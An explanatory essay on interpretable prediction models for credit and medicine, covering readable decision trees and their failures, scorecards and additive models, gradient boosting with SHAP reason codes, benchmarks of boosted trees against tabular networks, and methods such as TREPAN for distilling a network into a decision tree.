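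POTTER, a calculator that surgeons use before emergency operations, is a decision tree trained on about 400,000 patients from an American surgical registry. Its developers reported an AUC of about 0.92 for predicting death, and it also predicts 18 specific complications. The surgeon answers questions in a phone app, and as *Predictive Models for Necrotizing Soft Tissue Infections* explains, each answer determines the next question.

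That makes POTTER pleasant to use, but doesn't make it easy to understand. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* criticizes its trees for having hundreds of decision nodes and dozens of levels, and for still predicting less well than random forests. A surgeon can follow her own patient's path, but she is unlikely to notice that a neighbouring branch gives very different predictions for similar patients.

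### A readable tree that failed elsewhere

*An interpretable mortality prediction model for COVID-19 patients* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presents a tree simple enough to understand at a glance. The researchers used three measurements from the blood samples of 485 patients in the Wuhan region: lactic dehydrogenase (LDH), which rises when tissue breaks down; C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation; and lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. The tree predicts death if LDH is high. If LDH is lower, it predicts survival unless C-reactive protein is high and lymphocytes are low. The researchers reported over 90% accuracy more than ten days in advance.

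The evidence was thinner than that figure suggests, because only 13 of the 110 patients in the test set died. Retraining the same kind of tree on 1,000 random selections of the training data produces trees that catch between 62% and 100% of the deaths in the test set. The ten-day claim has problems too. *Machine Learning Based Clinical Decision Support System for Early COVID-19 Mortality Prediction* points out that many of the blood samples were taken close to the day of death or discharge, when prediction is easiest. The tree's F1 score, which combines the share of predicted deaths that were real with the share of real deaths it caught, was 0.97 one day before the outcome but 0.68 at 17 days before.

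Other hospitals then tested the tree. Quanjel, van Holten and colleagues did so in the Netherlands in *Replication of a mortality prediction model in Dutch patients with COVID-19*, and *Prognostic value of serum/plasma neurofilament light chain for COVID‐19‐associated mortality* reports that it failed there. The latter paper also describes a new model built from the tree's three measurements plus age and sex. This model had an AUC of 0.91 on the patients used to build it and 0.60 in one of the study's other groups, which is hard to tell from guessing at that sample size. Dupuis and colleagues reported "limited applicability" in intensive care, and another critique is titled *External validation demonstrates limited clinical utility of the interpretable mortality prediction model* (2021).

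One likely cause is that 45% of the training patients died. A tree built on data where nearly half the patients die will tend to predict too many deaths in a hospital where one in ten die. Reading the three tests would not reveal this, because the thresholds look sensible and agree with medical knowledge. A doctor could see from the tree that it ignored age, and might well have objected, but she would have needed her own hospital's records to find out whether the LDH threshold worked there.

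### The FICO data and Rudin's argument

The most familiar test of readable models in lending is a set of 10,459 home-equity credit applications that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, released for a competition in 2018. The task is to predict from 23 inputs whether the borrower will fall seriously behind on payments. Tu and Fan convert these inputs into 758 yes/no facts. In their experiments, trees of depth 5, which can have up to 32 leaves, did best on new applicants.

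There are also many good trees to choose from. Babbar and colleagues looked for every tree that came within 0.01 of the best possible score on the FICO data, with λ set to 0.02, and their fast method found 528. It processed ten resampled versions of the data in under six minutes, while an exhaustive method took about an hour and a half.

This abundance is central to the case for readable models in Rudin's 2019 journal article. Her objection to surrogates would carry less weight if opaque models were much more accurate, but she argues that complex models often do not perform significantly better than simple ones when the data has meaningful inputs, as credit files and medical records do, and has been prepared carefully. If hundreds of models predict about equally well, she reasons, at least one is likely to be readable. She proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy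 an opaque model when a readable one performs as well.

Rudin has a good example in the FICO competition, which asked entrants to build an opaque model and explain it. A Duke University team that included her instead submitted a readable model, and reported that it was about as accurate as the opaque ones they had tried.

The claim does not hold everywhere. Vidal and Ferry accept that many models can perform almost identically, and they also recommend choosing a transparent one from among them. But they write that single trees are "rarely competitive for complex prediction tasks", even when a search has found the best tree of its size. The income survey described earlier fits both views, since the small tree fell far behind the ensemble but the ten rules came close. Rudin could fairly answer that she was defending readable models in general, and that a poor result for one small tree is only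 a reason to try another kind of readable model.

Another reply is that the explanation may be missing, but that this often doesn't matter. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, because they had good evidence that it did. On this view, a hospital should care most about whether a model has been shown to work on patients like its own. The COVID-19 tree supports his argument, since careful testing elsewhere exposed faults that reading the tree could not. His argument is much weaker in American lending, because Ana's lender must give her its reasons for refusing her, however accurate its model is.

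Rudin's rule applies only where a readable model performs as well as a black box, and much of the dispute is about how often that happens. A lender can check this for its own data in an afternoon by fitting both models and comparing them on loans left out of the training data. I think her position is the right default for lending, because looking for a readable model takes little effort, and without one the lender would have to defend explanations that it can't be sure are true.

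### Scorecards and additive models

None of this shows that the readable model should be a tree. Vidal and Ferry count scoring systems among the easiest models to understand, and note that they are especially common in credit scoring and healthcare. A scoring system gives points for each fact and adds them up. Behind a traditional credit scorecard there is usually a logistic regression, which has the form

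log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where p is the chance of default, each x is a fact about the applicant, and each b is the weight that the regression gives it. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of default. Because the weights add up on a logarithmic scale, the lender can convert them into points that multiply the odds.

Suppose Ana's lender uses a scorecard on which the odds of default start at 1 to 24, a 4% chance, and double with each point. Debt payments over 40% of income add one point, a missed payment adds two, and less than six months in a job adds two. Ana has three points, one for her debt payments and two for a missed payment, so her odds are 8 to 24, a 25% chance of default, and the lender refuses her. Without the missed payment, she would have one point and a risk of about 8%.

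The scorecard ranks the reasons for Ana's refusal, which her path through the tree does not. Her missed payment added twice as many points as her debts, so the lender knows which to put first in its notice. But the scorecard gives everyone with a new job the same two points. An applicant with large debts, a new job and no missed payments also has three points and is refused, whereas the loan tree approves her at 12% because her path does not include a test of her job. If a new job does not add risk for people like her, the scorecard will keep wrongly refusing them until someone adds a special rule.

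Like a scorecard, a generalised additive model adds up one contribution per input, but each contribution can follow a curve. For instance, the risk from age might stay flat until 60 and then climb steeply, and a doctor can check the curve on a graph.

Caruana and colleagues showed in 2015 why that is useful. They fitted additive models, with a few terms for pairs of inputs, to the records of pneumonia patients and found that asthma appeared to lower the risk of death. The pattern was real, because patients with asthma went straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. Because asthma had its own term in the sum, the researchers could spot the problem and remove or correct that term. In a tree, asthma might appear on several branches, and removing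 one test would mean regrowing everything below it. Trees and rules can still reveal such problems, though. Researchers on an earlier project with the same data had noticed the asthma pattern because one of their methods produced readable rules, and they decided against using a neural network for fear of similar patterns they could not see.

In lending, the preferred readable model is therefore the scorecard, and even the Duke team's FICO entry was an additive model assembled from small scorecards. Doctors use branching rules and apps like POTTER, but they also rely on point scores such as APACHE III, which estimates the risk of death in intensive care. A small tree is the better choice when a fact matters only for some people and the analyst doesn't know in advance which ones. There is little reason to train a network to get a distilled tree that performs better than CART but worse than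 a scorecard. Anyone offered a distilled tree should therefore compare it with a scorecard or an additive model fitted to the same records, as well as with an ordinary tree.

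## Comparing single trees with tree ensembles and deep networks

Distilling a network is worthwhile only if the network predicts noticeably better than the other models a lender or hospital could use. For tabular data, the main alternative is usually a gradient-boosted tree ensemble. These ensembles are widely used in banks, and for years they predicted better than deep networks on most tabular datasets. A new kind of network now outperforms them on public benchmarks, but its advantage on a particular set of loans or patients may be too small to matter.

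### How gradient boosting works

Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, and each new tree predicts the errors left by the earlier trees. Suppose a lender divides its past borrowers into four groups of equal size and uses trees with only one test each to predict each group's default rate. Ana has large debts and a missed payment, so she belongs to the riskiest group.

The model starts by predicting the overall default rate, 20%, for every borrower. The algorithm then finds the test that best predicts the errors, which is the debt test. Borrowers with large debts default 10 percentage points more often than predicted, and the others 10 points less. The algorithm corrects only a fraction of this error, called the learning rate, so that no single tree has too much influence. The learning rate here is a half, so the first tree adds 5 points for large debts and subtracts 5 for smaller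 ones. The algorithm then calculates the new errors and repeats the search. The second tree tests for a missed payment, and the third tests debts again.

| Group | Actual rate | Start | After tree 1 (debts) | After tree 2 (missed payment) | After tree 3 (debts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large debts, missed payment | 40% | 20% | 25% | 29% | 31.5% |
| Large debts, none missed | 20% | 20% | 25% | 21% | 23.5% |
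| Smaller debts, missed payment | 16% | 20% | 15% | 19% | 16.5% |
| Smaller debts, none missed | 4% | 20% | 15% | 11% | 8.5% |

Ana's estimate is 20 + 5 + 4 + 2.5 = 31.5%. In general,

prediction = starting value + η × (tree 1 + tree 2 + … + tree M)

where η is the learning rate and M is the number of trees. For yes/no outcomes, the software usually adds up the trees on the same logarithmic scale as a scorecard and converts the total into a probability at the end.

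Ana has followed three paths, and each contributed part of her estimate. It is easy to see here that her debts added 7.5 points and her missed payment added 4. But one-test trees can only add separate effects. However many the lender used, the estimate for Ana's group would never exceed 38%, because only a tree with both tests on one path can capture the extra risk of having both problems. Real ensembles therefore use deeper trees. With 500 trees of depth 6, the ensemble would apply up to 3,000 tests to Ana, and large debts might raise her estimate in one tree and lower it in another.

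### Monotonic constraints

An ensemble can also learn patterns that no lender would want to defend. If the few past borrowers with five missed payments happened to default less often than those with four, an applicant with four missed payments could lower her estimated risk by missing a fifth. An analyst can prevent this with a monotonic constraint, which requires that the estimate never fall as missed payments increase, with everything else equal.

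The algorithm enforces the constraint while it builds each tree. It rejects any test on missed payments that would give a lower value to the group with more missed payments. It also has to stop later tests from undoing this order. For example, if the two branches of a test have values of 2 and 6, the algorithm can keep every value in the first branch at 4 or less and every value in the second at 4 or more. Every tree then obeys the constraint, so their sum does too.

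A constraint can reduce accuracy if the real relationship doesn't always go in one direction. It can also change who gets a loan. *Constrained machine learning models for credit default prediction* examines both effects by comparing boosted trees with and without constraints on data from Lending Club, an American online lender. For something like missed payments, a small loss of accuracy is usually acceptable, since the lender could hardly justify to a customer a score that improves with more missed payments. The constraint doesn't make 500 trees readable, though, so the lender still needs another way to find the reasons for a refusal.

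### From feature attributions to reason codes

Lenders often get those reasons from feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one prediction. SHAP, a popular method, bases its scores on a rule from game theory. An input's score is how much the average prediction changes when that input's value is revealed, averaged over every order in which the applicant's inputs could be revealed one at a time.

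If a lender uses deeper trees that reproduce the actual default rates in the table, Ana's estimate becomes 40%, 20 points above average. When SHAP adds her debts first, the average prediction rises from 20% to 30%, and her missed payment then raises it to 40%. In the other order, the missed payment raises it to 28% and her debts add the remaining 12 points. Averaged over the two orders, her debts contribute 11 points and the missed payment 9, which add up to the 20-point difference.

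Twenty inputs can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, but TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree ensembles, computes the attributions without going through them all. The online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* derives this algorithm and uses the attributions to write adverse action notices. The lender drops the inputs that lowered the applicant's risk and combines those that describe the same problem, such as balances on three credit cards. It then ranks the rest and translates the largest contributions into standard phrases called reason codes. Ana's might be "debt payments too high for income" and "recent missed payment". According to *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning*, the notice has to name the inputs but need not explain how or why they counted.

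Which of Ana's problems ranks first depends on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose large debts add 10 points of risk and a missed payment adds 8. If the lender compares her with approved applicants who have neither problem, her debts rank first, by 10 points to 8. But if three quarters of all applicants have large debts and a quarter have missed a payment, her debts add 2.5 points compared with the average applicant, and her missed payment adds 6. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with all applicants or with those at or just above the passing score, so two lenders with identical models could properly send Ana different main reasons.

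These attributions have an important advantage over reasons from a surrogate tree because they come from the model that makes the decision. But they don't show Ana what would have changed the result. In the earlier example, SHAP attributed 9 points to her missed payment, but her estimate would have fallen 20 points, from 40% to 20%, if she hadn't missed it.

Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested explanation tools on credit models with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre. The team built lending models, including logistic regressions and ensembles made with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program. They applied tools from seven companies and three free methods: SHAP; LIME, which fits a simple model around a single case; and permutation importance, which shuffles one input and measures how much accuracy falls. According to FinRegLab, the team checked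 whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same question about the same model. They also tested whether the tools could help a lender find a model that treated groups of applicants more equally.

The results were encouraging, but they do not justify trusting a tool's output without checking it. FinRegLab's *Explainability and fairness in machine learning for credit underwriting* concludes that the tools "hold promise" and that guidance from regulators could encourage more consistent and responsible use. No single tool was best at every task, so a lender should test its chosen tool on its own model. If the tool is reliable, then across a sample of refused applicants, improving the facts it identifies as reasons for refusal should lower the model's estimates by more than improving other facts chosen at random.

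### What banks mean by "tree-based"

When a bank reports that it uses tree-based models, it usually means ensembles. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms, gradient boosting accounted for 32% of reported uses of AI. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, came second with 10%, followed by random forests and decision trees. The survey covered every kind of use, from fraud detection to IT, so the shares for lending alone may differ. Among firms already using AI, 64% used Shapley-based explanations such as SHAP.

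European evidence on credit scoring is more specific but comes from fewer banks. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops that supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks mainly used tree-based models for credit scoring and fraud detection, and used neural networks mainly for fraud. None used generative AI to score credit, according to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), and AI models often ran alongside older tools. Six banks rated their credit-scoring AI as fully explainable and three as partly explainable, although they had no common definition of "explainable".

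These figures leave out many scorecards. Singh and colleagues note that it isn't yet clear whether logistic regression, the usual basis of a scorecard, counts as AI under the EU's AI Act. Ten of the 13 banks used AI for credit scoring. According to the ECB, those ten were about 67% of the large banks that reported having such a system in operation, which implies that about 15 of the roughly 110 large banks in the supervisors' data reported one. Most of the others presumably still rely on traditional scoring models.

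A newer UK survey, published in October 2026, shows a big shift towards generative AI, which now makes up 56% of reported AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The largest share of systems was in operations and IT, and firms remained reluctant to let autonomous systems approve outcomes for customers, so the shift doesn't mean that language models have replaced boosted trees in lending. The firms surveyed and the questions also changed between surveys, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

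A bank considering distillation probably already has a scorecard and may have a boosted ensemble, so it is unlikely to be choosing only between a network and a small tree. The network has to improve on the scorecard and any ensemble.

### Boosted trees against networks

Until recently, research supported the banks' preference for boosted trees. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared tree ensembles with deep networks on 45 datasets, mostly with about 10,000 training rows. The tree ensembles performed better and took much less computing. The networks had more trouble with uninformative inputs, which a tree can leave out of its tests. They also tended to learn smooth relationships, while real tables often contain sudden jumps. If risk rises sharply when debt payments pass 40% of income, a tree can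 capture the jump with one test.

Gunnarsson, vanden Broucke and colleagues (2021) reached a similar result for lending in *Deep learning for credit scoring*. XGBoost performed best of the methods they tried, and deeper networks did no better than shallow ones. In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) compared 19 methods on 176 datasets and found that the difference in performance between neural networks and boosted trees was often negligible, or smaller than the gain from lightly tuning the boosted trees.

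All these networks were trained from scratch on each table. A tabular foundation model is instead trained beforehand on a huge number of other tables. For TabPFN, a leading family of such models, these tables are mostly or entirely artificial. The lender gives the model the new application and the records of past borrowers with their outcomes, and the model makes a prediction in one pass without adjusting its weights.

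In the latest version, the final step for yes/no outcomes is close to a weighted average:

estimated risk = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ

Each y is 1 if a past borrower defaulted and 0 if they repaid, and the weights w add up to 1. Borrowers the network scores as more similar to Ana get larger weights. These weights fall short of an explanation because the network has 53 million parameters and computes similarity only after several layers have mixed the facts together. Ana could not tell from a list of the most similar borrowers which facts they had in common with her.

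Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, has published its own tests of the model against boosted trees. In *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the model beat XGBoost on every classification dataset with up to 10,000 rows and 500 inputs, and on 87% of larger ones with up to 100,000 rows. XGBoost ran with its default settings, which analysts can usually improve. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports a tougher comparison, against boosted trees that had been tuned and combined. TabPFN-3 still won about 80% of the time, and a paid version that does more computing for each prediction won 93%. The company also reports that, on 13 datasets with up to a million rows, TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees that had been tuned for eight hours.

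TabArena, a public benchmark maintained by researchers from many institutions, provides independent evidence. It has 51 datasets and gives every method the same training and test cases (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026). Citing TabArena's results, *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) places TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 at the top among foundation models. It also notes that CatBoost, another gradient-boosting program, performs very well without tuning. More models keep arriving, including TabFM and NVIDIA Kumo Tabular, which *Seldon TFM family* (2026) cites.

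Rejecting a network on the assumption that boosted trees always win on tables would therefore be out of date. But in TabArena's tasks, training and test cases are assumed to come from the same population. A lender fits its model to loans from past years and uses it on next year's applicants, whose jobs and debts may be quite different. Prior Labs used time-ordered tests for four large datasets with numeric outcomes, but default is a yes/no outcome. A lender needs to run its own test, training on older loans and evaluating on the most recent completed ones. TabPFN-3's licence permits internal evaluation, so a lender can include it in this test.

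### How much accuracy is worth a network

A win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins. A model that beats XGBoost by 0.001 in AUC on 41 of 51 datasets has a win rate of 80%, but a difference that small wouldn't be noticeable to a lender.

On ordinary tables, well-built models often differ in AUC by about 0.01 or 0.02, and the more complex model doesn't always score higher. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) give examples in *InterpretML*, which introduced software for explainable boosting machines, a type of additive model fitted by boosting. In predicting high income from census data, logistic regression scored about 0.91, and XGBoost and the additive model both scored about 0.93. On a small heart-disease dataset, the two readable models, logistic regression and the additive model, scored about 0.90 and XGBoost 0.85. Nori and colleagues were evaluating their own method, but *Enhancing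 ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) reports a similar outcome on Lending Club loans, where readable models with only 10 inputs performed comparably to an XGBoost model with nearly nine times as many.

The value of a 0.01 gap in AUC depends on the number of decisions. Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 of them would default, and the lender refuses the riskiest fifth. If the scores of defaulters and non-defaulters follow bell curves of the same width, a model with an AUC of 0.78 would catch about 542 defaulters, and one with an AUC of 0.79 would catch about 558. At a loss of $5,000 per default, refusing the 16 extra defaulters would save the lender $80,000, which could easily be less than the cost of building, checking and explaining a network. With a million applicants, the same gap would save $8 million.

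The lender also needs enough data to tell whether the gap is real. In a test on 1,000 loans with 100 defaults, the standard error of an AUC near 0.78 is almost 0.03. Testing both models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, because the models tend to make the same mistakes, but a difference of 0.01 could still easily be due to chance.

Besides the readable models, a lender should compare the network with a boosted ensemble that has monotonic constraints. If a readable model comes within about 0.01 of the network, most lenders should use it and skip distillation. If only the ensemble matches the network, the lender still doesn't need a network, because it can use the ensemble with feature attributions or train a small tree to imitate it. A network is worth distilling only if it performs clearly better than both and the tree can keep a useful part of that advantage. Prior Labs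 offers to distil TabPFN into tree ensembles, which makes predictions faster but doesn't give a single decision path to read.

### Images, text and long time series

Networks have a much clearer advantage when the data doesn't come in meaningful columns. A chest X-ray may contain a million pixels, and a doctor can learn almost nothing from the brightness of one. The same kind of shadow can appear in a slightly different place on each patient's image. Networks designed for images can learn to recognise it wherever it appears, while an ordinary tree would need separate tests for each position.

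Text is similar, because the meaning of a word in a doctor's note depends on the words around it, as with "stroke" in "history of stroke" and "no history of stroke." In Prior Labs' comparison on 50 tables that included text, models that could use the text did much better than those that ignored it. But one of the successful models was a version of CatBoost, so some of the gain came from having the text rather than from using a network to make the final prediction.

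The advantage of deep networks on long time series depends on the task. *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data* (Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2019) compared them with logistic regression on intensive-care records. To predict whether a patient would die in hospital, the regression used summaries of the first 48 hours, such as the average and lowest value of each measurement, while the networks used the full sequence. The best network scored an AUC of about 0.87, against 0.85 for the regression. The gap was wider, at about 0.91 against 0.87, when the models predicted at each hour whether a patient would die within the next 24 hours.

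The networks with the clearest advantage are the hardest to turn into an ordinary tree. A tree that imitated an X-ray network directly would have to test individual pixels, so its path would mean nothing to a doctor. A hospital could first convert each image into named measurements, such as the width of the heart relative to the chest, and train the tree on those. A doctor could then check every test in the tree, but the tree would miss anything in the image that the measurements left out.

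## Distilling a network into an ordinary decision tree

An analyst distils a network into an ordinary tree by growing the tree much as CART does, but training it to predict the network's outputs instead of the borrowers' outcomes. The main advantage is that the analyst doesn't run out of training data, because a lender has a limited number of past loans but its network can score any application, including invented ones. The methods differ mainly in which cases they give the network to score and how they use the scores.

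### The procedure

Suppose Ana's lender has trained a network on its 1,000 past loans and wants a tree that imitates it. The analyst first chooses applications for the network to score. These can include the 1,000 past applications, but applications the lender refused are also useful. A tree can't be fitted directly to refused applications, because nobody knows whether those applicants would have repaid. The network can estimate their risk, but it is extrapolating from people the lender approved, and the tree will copy its mistakes. Adding applications that weren't in the training data also helps, because networks are often overconfident about cases they were trained on.

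The analyst also has to choose the inputs that the tree can test. An ordinary tree can't divide one input by another. If the lender records debt payments and income separately, the tree needs many tests to approximate a rule that limits debt payments to 40% of income, but it needs only one if the analyst supplies the ratio. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026) gives an example from algebra, where the task is to tell what kind of roots a polynomial has. For quadratics, a network given only the coefficients a, b and c was right 99.3% of the time. A decision tree given the ratio b²/ac was right every time, and its threshold was close to the theoretical value of 4.

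The network then scores every application, and the analyst stores its estimates. This doesn't require access to the network's weights, so a bank can distil a model it rents from a vendor, if the contract allows it.

Next, the analyst grows a tree on these estimates, usually with a greedy search, and limits its size. Overfitting is much less of a danger with 100,000 scored cases than with a lender's own records, and a bigger tree will usually follow the network more closely, so the main reason to limit the size is that people have to read the tree. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) used 100,000 scored cases to distill networks that control a team of communicating agents. Each tree had about 1,800 tests at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. Those trees were meant for software that verifies the controllers, and 4,200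 tests are too many for a loan officer to work through.

Finally, the analyst measures the tree's fidelity to the network and its accuracy on real applications that were not used to build either model. The analyst then compares the tree's accuracy with that of a tree and a scorecard fitted directly to the records.

### Why soft labels help

Suppose a network gives five applicants default risks of 48%, 45%, 10%, 8% and 5%. If the analyst converts these risks into labels of "will default" or "will repay" at the usual cut-off of 50%, all five become "will repay". A group with only one label has a Gini impurity of zero, so the tree-building algorithm stops splitting and puts all five in the same leaf. A lender that relies on this tree would then approve the applicants with risks of 48% and 45%, even if its policy is to refuse anyone above 20%.

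If the analyst keeps the percentages, the tree can predict a number instead of a label. The algorithm then chooses the test that most reduces the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the network's estimate for each applicant and the average estimate for their group.

| Group | Average estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All five applicants | 23.2% | 0.183 |
| The two at 48% and 45% | 46.5% | 0.0005 |
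| The three at 10%, 8% and 5% | 7.7% | 0.0013 |

Any test that separates the first two applicants from the others cuts the squared error from about 0.183 to about 0.002. The lender would then refuse the first two and approve the other three.

An algorithm that chooses tests only by counting mistakes has the same problem even in a group with both labels. If no available test changes the predicted label, the algorithm chooses between the tests arbitrarily, as Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) show in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. Gini impurity avoids this in mixed groups, but it can't help choose a test for the five applicants, because their labels are all the same.

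The analyst could instead set the cut-off at the lender's limit of 20%. That would work for these five, but an applicant at 21% would get the same label as one at 48%. If the lender changed its limit, the analyst would also have to relabel every case and regrow the tree.

Soft labels also contain less noise than real outcomes. A borrower with a 20% risk of default either defaults or doesn't, so it takes about 400 such borrowers to estimate their default rate with a standard error of two percentage points. A handful of soft labels can show what the network predicts for the same group, though the network may be wrong.

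### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik designed their algorithm, TREPAN, to use the network's ability to label an unlimited number of cases. A conventional algorithm has fewer records to work with at each successive level of the tree. If 1,000 loans split evenly at every test, a group five tests down contains about 31 loans, and the threshold that best divides them may be due to chance. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each test. It takes the real records that reach that point in the tree and generates the rest, and the network labels them all.

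The invented cases have to satisfy every test on the path so far. To choose a test for applicants with large debts and a missed payment, TREPAN invents only applicants who have both. It draws each of their other inputs separately from that input's distribution in the training data. This is simple, but it ignores the connections between inputs, so TREPAN might invent a 19-year-old who has been in the same job for 25 years. The network wasn't trained on anyone like that, so its estimate could be almost anything, and the tree may use up tests imitating that estimate.

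TREPAN's tests are also more complicated than those of an ordinary tree. An "m-of-n" test is passed by anyone who meets at least m of n conditions, such as at least two of these three:

- debt payments over 40% of income
- a missed payment in the past year
- less than six months in the current job

Ana passes because she meets the first two. An ordinary tree would need five tests to express the same rule. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one, as long as the test improves. These tests make the tree smaller but the reasons for a refusal a little harder to state. Ana's notice would have to name the two conditions she met, not the test as a whole.

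Most tree algorithms finish one branch before they start the next. TREPAN always expands the node (a point in the tree) where it could gain the most fidelity, which it estimates as

priority = reach × (1 − fidelity)

A node's reach is the share of all cases that arrive at it, and its fidelity is the share of those cases on which the tree agrees with the network. Suppose 30% of applicants reach one node, where the tree agrees with the network on 80% of them. The node's priority is 0.30 × (1 − 0.80) = 0.06, so 6% of all applicants reach this node and get a different answer from the tree than from the network. Another node has a reach of 5% and a fidelity of 50%, so its priority is 0.05 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.025. TREPAN expands the node with priority 0.06 first, even though its fidelity is higher.

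This is a sensible way to use a limited number of tests, but the tree can match the network poorly on small groups. If the 5% are self-employed applicants and TREPAN reaches its size limit before it expands their node, the tree's prediction will differ from the network's for about half of them. A lender that uses the tree as an explanation should therefore check fidelity for small groups as well as for all applicants together.

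TREPAN turns a node into a leaf when there is at least 95% confidence that the network gives the same output for at least 95% of the cases that reach it. Craven and Shavlik also limited each tree to 15 tests. They compared TREPAN with C4.5, a conventional algorithm similar to CART, on four datasets.

| Dataset | Records | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in tree (C4.5 / TREPAN) |
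|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters (switches for genes in DNA) | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein-coding regions of DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Votes in the US Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

TREPAN closed between 29% and 80% of the gap in accuracy between C4.5 and the network. Its advantage over C4.5 was statistically significant on every dataset except promoters. Counting tests somewhat understates the complexity of TREPAN's trees, because one m-of-n test can contain several conditions. The heart-disease trees had 20.8 conditions with TREPAN and 17.5 with C4.5. On the protein data, however, TREPAN used only 36 conditions, compared with 155 for C4.5.

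Most of TREPAN's improvement over C4.5 seems to have come from the network rather than the m-of-n tests. Craven and Shavlik also ran ID2-of-3, which uses m-of-n tests but learns from the records alone, and on heart disease it was right for 74.6% of patients.

The teachers in these experiments were very small. Each had one layer of at most 40 hidden units, the units between the inputs and the output. Craven and Shavlik chose the number by cross-validation, and zero was an option. A network with no hidden units is in effect a logistic regression, so some of the teachers may have been no more complicated than a scorecard. A lender whose best teacher was a logistic regression could use it directly instead of distilling it into a tree.

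### Model extraction

*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) improves on the way TREPAN invents cases. Its method describes the training data as a mixture of clusters, each with its own bell curve for every input. One cluster might contain young applicants in new jobs, and another older applicants who have been in theirs for decades. Each invented applicant comes from one cluster, so the method is very unlikely to invent a 19-year-old with 25 years in a job. Within a cluster, though, it still draws every input separately, so it can miss finer connections between inputs.

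The method also has an efficient way of inventing people who reach a particular node. Suppose 70% of applicants belong to cluster A, where debt payments average 30% of income, and 30% belong to cluster B, where they average 50%. The standard deviation is 10 points in both. To invent applicants with debt payments above 40%, the method works out how much of each cluster lies above that line:

A: 0.70 × 0.159 = 0.111

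B: 0.30 × 0.841 = 0.252

It therefore takes about 31% of the new applicants from A and 69% from B, and draws their debt payments only from the part of the curve above 40%. An older method by Breiman and Shang draws people from the whole population and discards those who don't reach the node. It would need about 500,000 draws to get 1,000 usable cases at a node that one applicant in 500 reaches.

Bastani and colleagues prove that as the number of invented cases grows, the tree converges to the "exact greedy tree", which a greedy algorithm would grow if it could score an infinite number of people from the mixture. The proof assumes, among other things, that two tests never tie exactly for best. With enough invented cases, sampling error becomes negligible, but the tree may still not match the network. A greedy algorithm can miss tests that are useful only in combination, a tree with 15 tests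 can be too small, and the mixture may not resemble the lender's real applicants.

The main experiment used the records of 578 patients from one healthcare provider to predict the risk of type 2 diabetes. The teacher was a random forest, not a network, but the method works the same way for both. At every tree size, the distilled trees matched the forest's predictions more closely than either CART trees trained on the forest's outputs or trees built with Breiman and Shang's method.

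The forest itself was a poor model, with an F1 score of 0.24. Only 11.8% of the patients had diabetes, and if that was also the rate among the test patients, labelling everyone "high risk" would have scored about 0.21. We can therefore learn a lot from the experiment about copying a model, but very little about predicting diabetes.

The tree did reveal a serious fault in the forest. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the forest treated those with certain other diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low risk. A physician said these conditions have no known connection with diabetes, but suggested that patients who had them were more likely to have seen a doctor in the past year. The doctor may have advised them on how to lower their risk. The data supported this explanation, since patients in this group who had not seen a doctor had a higher risk than those with one visit.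 A hospital that used the forest to choose patients for preventive care might have passed over people because an earlier visit had helped them. Ordinary importance scores for the whole forest would not have shown the problem, because the diagnoses in that part of the tree mattered only in this group and none was among the forest's 40 most influential inputs.

Bastani and colleagues also asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions about the diabetes tree and about a shorter list of if-then rules that described the same forest. The students did better with the tree overall. On a question about which conditions mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with the tree and 65% with the list. This is good evidence that people can follow a tree of 31 nodes (tests and leaves), although a loan applicant without the students' training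 might find the same tree baffling.

Inventing cases helped less when the teacher was a network. On three small medical datasets, the fidelity (F1 score) of the tree distilled with invented cases was only 0.007 to 0.033 higher than that of a CART tree trained on the network's labels for the real records. An analyst who already has thousands of real applications may gain very little from inventing more.

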